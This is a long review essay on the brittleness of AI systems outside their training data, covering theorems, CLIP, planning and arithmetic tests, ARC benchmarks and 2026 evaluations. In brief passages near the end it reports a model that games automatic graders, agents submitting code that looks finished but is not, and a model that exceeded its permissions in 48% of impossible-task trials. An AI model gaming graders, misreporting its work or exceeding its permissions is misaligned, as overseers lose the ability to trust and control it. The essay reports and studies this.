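The proof of the paper's main theorem on fragility doesn't support its conclusion that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy an agent's general competence. The paper counts an agent as competent if its failure rate is below some tolerance, and the proof works only for shifts larger than that tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 10% and the agent currently fails 2% of its tasks. Moving 5% of cases onto a task that it always fails raises the rate to 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%, so the agent still counts as competent. The shift would have to exceed about 8% to push the rate above 10%. A tiny shift is enough only if the agent's failure rate is already very close to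 the tolerance, or if the standard allows no failures at all.

A second theorem in the paper, on the impossibility of universal robustness, has a similar fault. It assumes that some disturbance makes the agent worse on a share of tasks, however small, and concludes that the agent isn't robust. But the paper's definition of robustness allows losses on some share of tasks, so the proof is valid only if that share is zero. If the definition allows losses on 10% of tasks, for example, a disturbance that affects 1% doesn't violate it.

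The paper also argues that no program can check, for every possible agent, whether that agent is generally competent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs. An evaluator can still test a particular agent on a large sample of tasks and estimate its failure rate. If each agent's running time is limited and the list of tasks is finite, the evaluator could in principle run any agent on every task.

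In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) calls it a "chronological impossibility" to solve shifting problems such as medical prognosis by scaling, because data go out of date before anyone can collect enough. This is a quantitative claim, not a theorem, and the paper's figures for intensive care don't support it well. In that example, data stay useful for about three years and there are 7,000 usable patient stays a year, which gives 21,000 stays against a minimum requirement of 1,200. Lukas concedes that this looks sufficient "at face value" but argues that a model needs far more data when conditions shift, without saying how much.

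Lukas also compared two models that predicted deaths in intensive care over several years. The AUC of a neural network fell from 0.954 to 0.760, while that of a simple formula stayed close to 0.73. Lukas considers this a result in the formula's favor because its AUC fell less. But the network's AUC in its worst period was 0.740, still higher than the formula's 0.716 in its own worst period. The comparison is good evidence that the network's early results were misleading, but not that a hospital would have done better with the formula.

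Proofs by diagonalisation give no idea of how much error to expect on a real task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to supply this with a "reliability ceiling", the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves:

R* = (uncertainty before seeing the input − uncertainty after) / uncertainty before

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book "the usual hotel", and there are four equally likely hotels. Identifying the right one would take two yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the request mentions a city with two of the hotels, 1 bit remains and R* is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The proof uses the principle that processing a message can't add information about something the message doesn't reveal. The ceiling therefore applies to models of any size, and to a human assistant who sees only the same request.

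Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more information would remove and a part that depends on taste. The assistant could look up past bookings, but no database contains the objectively best ending for a poem. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 1. The kiwi problem also contains all the information needed to solve it, so a lack of information can't explain why models got it wrong.

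### What the theorems rule out

Together, the theorems rule out an unconditional guarantee that a system will work on inputs unlike its training data. Any such guarantee has to assume that the new inputs resemble the old ones in some respect, that one rule works for both, or that the system has learned the causes that stay the same. Adding parameters doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, and people also need one when they generalize to unfamiliar situations.

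The theorems also limit how well a program can notice that conditions have changed, and failing to notice is the other half of brittleness. A program can often detect a change in its inputs, as the classifier that estimates d does. But no check on the inputs can reveal concept shift, in which only the right answers change. The program, or a person in its place, can learn of that only from the results.

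None of the theorems compares machines with people. They don't rule out a system that handles unfamiliar cases at least as well as a careful person with the same information and signals uncertainty when it should. They also don't show that larger versions of present systems will do this, because the most encouraging result about size, the law of robustness, gives only the minimum size needed for robustness.

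## Large pretrained models and the failures that remained, 2020 to 2026

Every AI system must assume something about how new cases resemble old ones, but developers can try to reduce the number of cases that are new. From about 2020 the leading systems were pretrained models, which first learn from an enormous general collection of text or pictures and only later, if at all, from examples of a particular task. Pretraining might teach a model something that carries over to situations unlike any in the collection, or the collection might be so large that few situations fall outside it. Either would raise scores on most tests, so researchers needed tests designed to distinguish between them.

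### CLIP and pictures that were not photographs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both so that a picture's list is close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a leopard", and CLIP picks the caption whose list is closest to the picture's. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet's pictures without training on ImageNet's labels.

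Used this way, CLIP was exactly as accurate on the ImageNet test as ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, but their accuracy differed greatly on shifted tests.

| Test | What it contains | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from the same source | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
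| ImageNet Sketch | Drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, cartoons and so on | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier network got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Some of these tests use fewer categories than ImageNet, so it is safer to compare the columns than the rows. The last row also overstates CLIP's advantage, because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, misclassified. The sketches were not selected that way, and the robustness gap on them still fell from 51 points to 16.

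Radford and colleagues thought CLIP was still brittle. It read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. They searched its training data and found almost no similar images. They wrote that CLIP tried to get around the problem by relying on its training data being varied enough to cover everything, which they called "a naive assumption".

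Learning from captions also gave CLIP a new weakness. Another group at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Words in a picture often help predict its caption, so CLIP learned to rely on them as a shortcut.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the number of pictures, the use of language and the training method. Only the choice of pictures made much difference. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr text for more than 460,000 ImageNet pictures and used CLIP's method to train a network on the pictures and text. The network was no more robust than those trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels.

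CLIP's advantage on shifted tests might have come from seeing the test pictures, or very similar ones, during training. In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported that CLIP kept most of its advantage when trained without the pictures most similar to those in each shifted test. The next year they removed all drawings, paintings and other renditions from the training data. A CLIP model trained only on natural photographs did much worse on renditions than one trained on a mixture.

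The two experiments show fairly clearly that most of CLIP's robustness on pictures came from training data that covered a larger domain, within which it generalised well. CLIP had not memorised its tests, since it could recognise drawings unlike any particular drawing it had seen, but it needed to have seen drawings in training.

### Blocks under other names

This kind of experiment is harder to run on language models because their training text is often secret and too large to search properly. Researchers instead changed the test questions in ways that shouldn't matter.

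In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested whether language models could plan in the blocks world, the setting SHRDLU had used half a century earlier. They described the rules in plain English, gave a starting arrangement and a goal, and asked for a plan. Most problems involved only three to five blocks. The first models they tried solved a few percent of the problems, whereas about three in four people solved the one they were given.

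The researchers then disguised the same problems by changing the vocabulary. Picking up a block became "attack", putting it down became "succumb", and stacking it on another became "overcome". The prompt still stated when each action was possible and what it changed, so the planning was no harder. A conventional planning program ignores what the names mean and solves both versions equally fast.

The language models did much worse when the names in a problem were changed. In 2024 tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems about blocks but 0.8% of the disguised ones, which had the same rules. It could not have been working mainly from those rules, so it must have relied heavily on what people usually write about blocks.

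OpenAI then released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when meaningless strings of letters replaced the words. That was a very large improvement on 0.8%, and no developer had achieved it just by making the earlier kind of model larger.

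o1-preview did worse on two further tests. It solved about 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves. Given problems with no solution, it recognised only 27% as impossible and produced a complete but unworkable plan for 54%, which is the silent error McCarthy had complained of.

In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared three newer models with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Renaming everything in the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models. The weakness that looked like a limit of language models in 2022 was due at least partly to how developers had trained them.

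### Arithmetic with changed numbers and idle remarks

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied the same idea to GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that had memorised the published problems should do worse on the new versions.

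Most models did, but usually not by much. GPT-4o's accuracy barely moved, and several smaller models lost a few points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that chance accounted for many of these differences. A model that is right 85% of the time will vary by about

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036

or 3.6 points, from one set of 100 questions to another, even if its ability stays exactly the same. They also noticed that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the sums harder. So the changed numbers are weak evidence of memorisation, at least in the better models.

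Irrelevant remarks like the one about the small kiwis did far more damage. In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and some paper at $19, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. He pays

24 × 6.75 + 10 × 11 + 19 = $291

but some models took off 10% and answered $261.90. With such remarks added, accuracy fell by about 65 points for the worst-affected model, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

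Random variation can't explain drops of that size. The probable cause is a habit, learned from school exercises, of using every number given, since nearly every number in those exercises is needed. The habit works well within the training distribution but badly outside it. Many pupils have it too, and the Apple group gave no human scores for comparison. As with the blocks, the reasoning model did best, which suggests that more training of that kind would shrink the problem.

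### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Apple group soon turned to the reasoning models themselves. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave them four puzzles that can be made steadily larger without any new rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks the shortest solution takes

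2^N − 1 moves

which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

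Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason. Others objected to the scoring, and some of their objections were sound.

One objection concerned the length of the answers. The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi within a limit of 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes, often a few letters each). If a move takes about ten tokens, a puzzle with thirteen disks needs about 82,000, so no model could have solved one with thirteen or more, however well it understood the puzzle. The limit explains the zero scores on the largest puzzles, but accuracy began to collapse at about eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens.

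The scoring also counted a solution as wrong if it contained a single bad move. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) 77% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) 36% of the time. A sharp fall in the score can therefore come from a small, constant error rate, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model stops understanding the puzzle beyond some size.

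The most embarrassing fault was in a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but no solution exists in those cases. Alex Lawsen, who pointed this out, also reported that models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks when he let them write a program to print the moves.

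A Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela then repeated the tests more carefully. When the group used only river crossings that have a solution, the models easily handled more than 100 pairs, so the original paper was wrong about that puzzle. It had a point about the Tower of Hanoi, because the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

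In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues overcame that obstacle too, using a small, cheap model. Their program split a twenty-disk puzzle into single moves, asked the model for each move several times and chose the answer with a clear lead in votes. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The improvement came from the harness, the software around the model, so the collapse was a limit of long single answers, not of every system built from such models. People still had to divide up the task and supply the strategy, much as the builders of expert systems had done.

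### Humanity's First Exam

All these results concern models that were out of date by late 2026. By then, OpenAI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed to be unfamiliar. The best recent test of whether leading models still fail on simple variations is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It contains 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

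The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. This extends the design of GSM-Symbolic to pictures and many more skills, from basic arithmetic to following instructions about what to leave out. DeepMind published only 112 of the questions to stop developers from training on the answers.

On a single try, the top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They also solved every family of questions at least once. But the main score counts only families that a model gets entirely right, and the same five averaged 85.8% on it. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports individual scores of 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the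 weakest model.

The fall from about 97% to 85.8% sounds like evidence of hidden unreliability. Whether it is depends on how many answers a model needs to get right. If a family took four correct answers, a model that was right 97% of the time and erred at random would complete

0.97^4 = 0.885

or 88.5% of families, close to what the five leaders managed. But Faisal explains that a family takes sixteen, because the model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) likewise refers to sixteen correct answers in a row. The right comparison is therefore the first row below.

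| If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors… | Share of families entirely right |
|---|---|
| strike each of the 16 answers independently | 0.97^16 = 61% |
| always hit the same questions, scattered across families | 0.97^4 = 88.5% |
| always hit the same whole families | 97% |
| Measured average of the top five | 85.8% |

Independent errors would have produced a far larger drop than the one DeepMind measured. The family score therefore shows that errors are concentrated in certain families, but it doesn't reveal any unreliability beyond the 3% of answers that were wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, its family score would have been 70%, but it was 92.4%. That shortfall is equivalent to failing about ten of the 136 families. If all its errors were in ten families, it would have been wrong 29% of the time on those families.

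Clustered errors are easier to manage than scattered ones, provided somebody finds out where they are. They also weaken a common warning about agents, repeated by Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, that a model with 97% accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps. If errors are independent, such a model's chance of finishing a task falls below half at 23 steps. But a model that errs only on certain kinds of step might finish thousands of tasks that don't include them, and regularly fail one that does.

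DeepMind kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers judged that a failure would be shocking. Like ImageNet-A, the exam is therefore built from examples that models had already failed on, and the 2% to 4% of wrong answers is almost certainly higher than these models' error rate on easy questions in general. The selection is a smaller problem for comparisons between models, although it may make the five that DeepMind used look somewhat worse relative to the others.

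At least three of four human raters had answered each starting question in the final set correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models. They probably slipped through haste or boredom and would have corrected most of their mistakes on a second look. Even so, the exam provides no evidence that the best models are less accurate than people on simple questions, though it is still strange which questions the models miss.

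Those are mostly questions about pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, these included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Questions with pictures made up 58% of the exam. Even allowing for that, a question with a picture led to a visual error about twice as often as a text question led to an error of any kind.

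Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A likely reason is that a model first converts the picture into numbers, and if those numbers don't record which of two crossing lines is on top, later reasoning can't recover it. A harness that lets a model zoom in on part of a picture allows it to look again, much as the MIT vision programs of 1970 could, but the exam allowed no tools.

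The wide range of scores, from 18.6% to 92.4%, suggests that much of this weakness is an incremental limit. The lowest scores came from the small, fast models that companies sell for cheap everyday use, which matters because many people use them. Most of the questions were secret, so the best models can't have scored well just by having seen them. DeepMind is already looking for replacement questions through a public competition, which runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If people find such questions easily, the best models' success on the existing question families will have been a poor guide to how they handle new ones.

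### A puzzle solver that failed on solved puzzles

Researchers call this mix of excellent performance and basic mistakes jagged ability. It is hard to explain in a commercial model because outsiders don't know its training data. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training his own small model on a single puzzle.

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid of fifteen numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until all the tiles are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence: sixteen symbols for the starting board, then the number of each tile moved, then a full stop. He used an ordinary program to solve a million random boards and trained a model of the same type as ChatGPT to continue such sentences.

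The model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards. It could not have memorised them, because it had seen only a million of the more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It had assigned a probability of more than 97% to its first wrong moves, so its errors could not be detected from low confidence.

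The explanation is that easy boards rarely turn up by chance. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. People find these boards easiest because they need the fewest moves, but they were also the least like the boards the model was trained on.

In one sense the model had met the easy positions constantly, because every solution in its training data passes through a board one move from the end. But in those solutions the position came after a long series of moves, whereas in Bhatia's test it was the opening description. A person who understood the puzzle would see that the boards are the same. The model had learned to continue sentences of a certain kind, and the test used a different kind.

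A few thousand easy boards in the training data would presumably have fixed this fault. The example shows how jagged ability can arise, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happens in large models, whose training data contain countless examples of simple counting. The explanation fits best with simple requests that are rarely written down. For example, one of DeepMind's published questions is about the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, which few people have had reason to write out.

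More varied training data might reduce brittleness, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) measured by how much. The models had to write a short arithmetic program given its inputs and outputs. The researchers listed every possible program with up to six operations, so they knew exactly how far each test case was from the training data, which nobody can know for a commercial model.

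They separated two kinds of shift. In the first, the test programs were of the same types as the training programs, but in different proportions. In this case, choosing training programs that varied in both structure and behaviour raised first-attempt success from about 10% to about 19%. In the second, the test programs had structures outside the range of the training data, and performance dropped by more than 30%.

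More computing power helped with both, but each further gain required multiplying it again. If a tenfold increase added five points, for example, the next five would take another tenfold increase. Voigt and colleagues concluded that models will need to be combined with programs that search through possible answers. Their models were small and trained only on arithmetic programs, so the figures don't apply to GPT-6. As with CLIP, though, more varied training data brought large gains within the range of that data and much smaller gains outside it.

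### When the model has the fact and ignores it

McCarthy blamed brittleness on a lack of common sense. Large language models have learned a great deal of common-sense knowledge, so researchers can now test whether having it is enough to prevent brittleness.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models multiple-choice problems in which one action is normally the safe one, then added a fact that made it harmful. For example, waiting before shutting down a program on a company's file server is usually sensible, but it is dangerous if the program is encrypting everybody's files. They counted how often a model that had first chosen correctly kept the same answer after the new fact made it wrong.

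On the safety problems, the models wrongly kept the same answer in 32.4% of cases on average. The figure was 15.1% on ordinary common sense questions with a similar twist, and all 12 models did worse on safety. Models that did well on the original problems could still fail on the changed ones. In one group of problems, about dividing scarce resources, every model scored above 90% before the change, but the share of answers that wrongly stayed the same ranged from 13.7% to 90%.

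The researchers then asked three of the models to predict what would happen if someone took the usual action. In 271 of 320 cases where a model had stuck to the wrong answer, it correctly predicted the harm. So, unlike MYCIN with its tetracycline rule, the models mostly had the information they needed to make an exception but still followed the rule.

Distrust of the source explains little of this failure, although part of it may be justified caution, since an assistant that drops its safety rules whenever someone types a new "fact" would be easy to abuse. When Choi and Kwon told seven of the models that the new information was verified, the share of unchanged answers fell only from 25% to 22.5%, and telling them to work out the best option afresh brought it to 19.9%. Telling them that the information was unverified raised the share to 44.4%.

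Size doesn't explain it well either. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was the worst at 77.6%, and a version with 70 billion scored 38%. But Qwen3, with 32 billion, was the best of the 12 at 16.2%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 22.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.8%. Differences in safety training seem a more likely cause, and those are easier to change than a model's size. All 12 models were older than the ones that were given DeepMind's exam.

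### Uneven success at research work

Ability is just as uneven in paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's coding agents perform on tasks from its own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

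The models were improving quickly overall. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

A success rate of 25% may only mean that model-serving code is harder to write, and a manager who knows the rate can give that work to someone else. Failures are a bigger problem when the agent submits code that looks finished but isn't, or when nobody has measured the success rate for that kind of task. A small firm trying an agent on its accounts for the first time has no past tasks from which to calculate a rate, whereas OpenAI has thousands.

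There is less evidence on real work from outside the AI companies, but it supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

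A common complaint is that the newest models misread what people want. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant it to do, and that it is very good at producing whatever an automatic grader would reward. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions. It is still awkward for OpenAI, which had presented the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as much better at understanding users' intentions. In OpenAI's test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI had designed that test around a known incident, and users bring requests that no one at the company has seen.

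## The dispute over scale and the ARC tests, 2018 to 2026

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, created the ARC tests, which use puzzles that a model's developers have never seen. The puzzles stand in for unforeseen requests, which no one can write into a test. ARC became the main set of tests used in a dispute about scale that had begun the year before. Chollet, Gary Marcus, Rich Sutton and Judea Pearl held the best-known positions in the dispute, and they had quite different views on what would take AI further.

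### Four forecasts

Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). One of his examples was a network that played the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When researchers at Vicarious moved the paddle a few pixels higher or added a wall in the middle of the screen, the network played much worse. Marcus concluded that it had no concept of a paddle or a wall, only responses to particular arrangements of pixels. He wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic models, in which a rule such as "balls bounce off walls" applies to any ball and any wall. He expected networks to keep failing after small changes until researchers did this.

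Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that search and learning, which can use ever more computing, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases researchers, but progress then levels off. This had happened in chess, Go and speech recognition. Sutton was not predicting that language models would succeed, however, and he told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions.

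Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out most of the detail, his measure is

intelligence ≈ (skill at new tasks, weighted by their difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

By this definition, a program that learns a new game in 100 practice games is far more intelligent than one that starts with the same knowledge and needs 10 million to play equally well. Chollet expected larger models to become more skilled at familiar tasks without getting much better at new ones.

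Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that fitting data can reveal which things occur together but not what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose a hotel is busy for half the year. It charges its high price on 90% of nights in the busy season and 10% of nights in the quiet season, and its chance of filling up is as follows:

| | High price | Low price |
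|---|---|---|
| Busy season | 80% | 90% |
| Quiet season | 20% | 40% |

The hotel's records show that it fills up on

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

of high-price nights, and on only 45% of low-price nights. A program that has fitted these records will correctly predict a full hotel when it sees a high price. But if the owner charged the high price all year, the hotel would fill up on

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

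of nights, compared with 65% at the low price. Pearl writes the 74% as P(full | high) and the 50% as P(full | do(high)). A program that has only prices and occupancy, without the seasons, cannot work out the second figure from any number of records. It needs a causal model or an experiment, as the theorem about robust agents and causal models also implies.

### Puzzles that each have their own rule

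Chollet published a set of puzzles with his 2019 paper, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow one rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to another grid. The puzzles assume only what a small child knows about objects, shapes and simple geometry. One in the public training set pairs 3 × 3 grids with 9 × 9 grids. This pair follows its rule, with # for a coloured cell:

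```
Input      Output

#.#        #.#...#.#
.#.        .#.....#.
#..        #.....#..
           ...#.#...
           ....#....
           ...#.....
           #.#......
           .#.......
           #........
```

The input has four coloured cells and the output has 16, or 4 × 4, so each coloured cell may have become a copy of the whole input. That also explains where the copies and empty blocks are. A solver might first guess that each coloured cell was enlarged into a solid 3 × 3 block, but the output would then have 4 × 9 = 36 coloured cells. The solver can check the copying idea on the other pairs before using it.

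Memorising this rule doesn't help with the next puzzle, which might require colouring in every enclosed area. The benchmark's designers also kept the test puzzles secret, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. According to the technical paper for a later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and the much more capable GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each test puzzle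 before the network answers.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. That is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.6 points. Four years of training bigger models on more text had added five points, so o3's result counts against the idea that this approach would be enough. The result fits Sutton's essay fairly well, since o3 had learned by reinforcement to search through a long series of thoughts. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public puzzles, so the format was familiar even though the test puzzles were not.

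ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% by July 2026.

The technical paper suggests that some of this progress may have come from a new kind of shortcut. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. Few test puzzles would then differ much from the training data. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3, which matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but not how much its score depended on that material.

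### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim by trying things. In the game cd82, for instance, one action turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner.

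The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too alike if one program could play both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. Random play could not complete a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then

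level score = (h / a)²

so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%, at which point ARC Prize stops the run. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent completes three of five levels, matching the baseline on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the third. Its score for the game is

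(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

Thinking is free. An agent can reason for an hour between two key presses without losing a point.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because it kept only those that at least two of ten testers from the public finished. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

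Even so, people were far ahead at first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%) and GPT-5.4 (0.20%). An agent would score 0.50% by completing only the first level, at the human pace, in about one of every thirteen five-level games.

### What the replays revealed

ARC Prize records every move, so researchers can study why a model got its score. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models from spring 2026, which had both scored under 1%.

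Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it to reach the goal. In cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also confused the games with games from their training data. GPT-5.5 used appearance as a shortcut and treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, then spent its actions testing rules that the game didn't have. ARC Prize found similar confusion with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several other games.

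Some of the successes were misleading too. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level happened to be one that could be completed despite this error. On the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching outlines, the model kept using the same assumption and never recovered.

ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 committed too firmly to wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 produced better ideas but kept dropping them. The test software may partly explain why GPT-5.5 dropped its ideas, since OpenAI found in July that the software had been deleting OpenAI models' private reasoning after every move.

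### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. Any notes the model writes in its visible reply stay in the record of the game. But reasoning models do most of their thinking in hidden text, which the harness discarded after each reply. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit allows only about 42 frames, while some levels take people 50 actions.

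OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

In April, ARC Prize had, with good reason, ruled out special harnesses on its official leaderboard. A harness that Duke University researchers had designed for a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so the skill was largely the designers' own. In response to OpenAI's results, Chollet still rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

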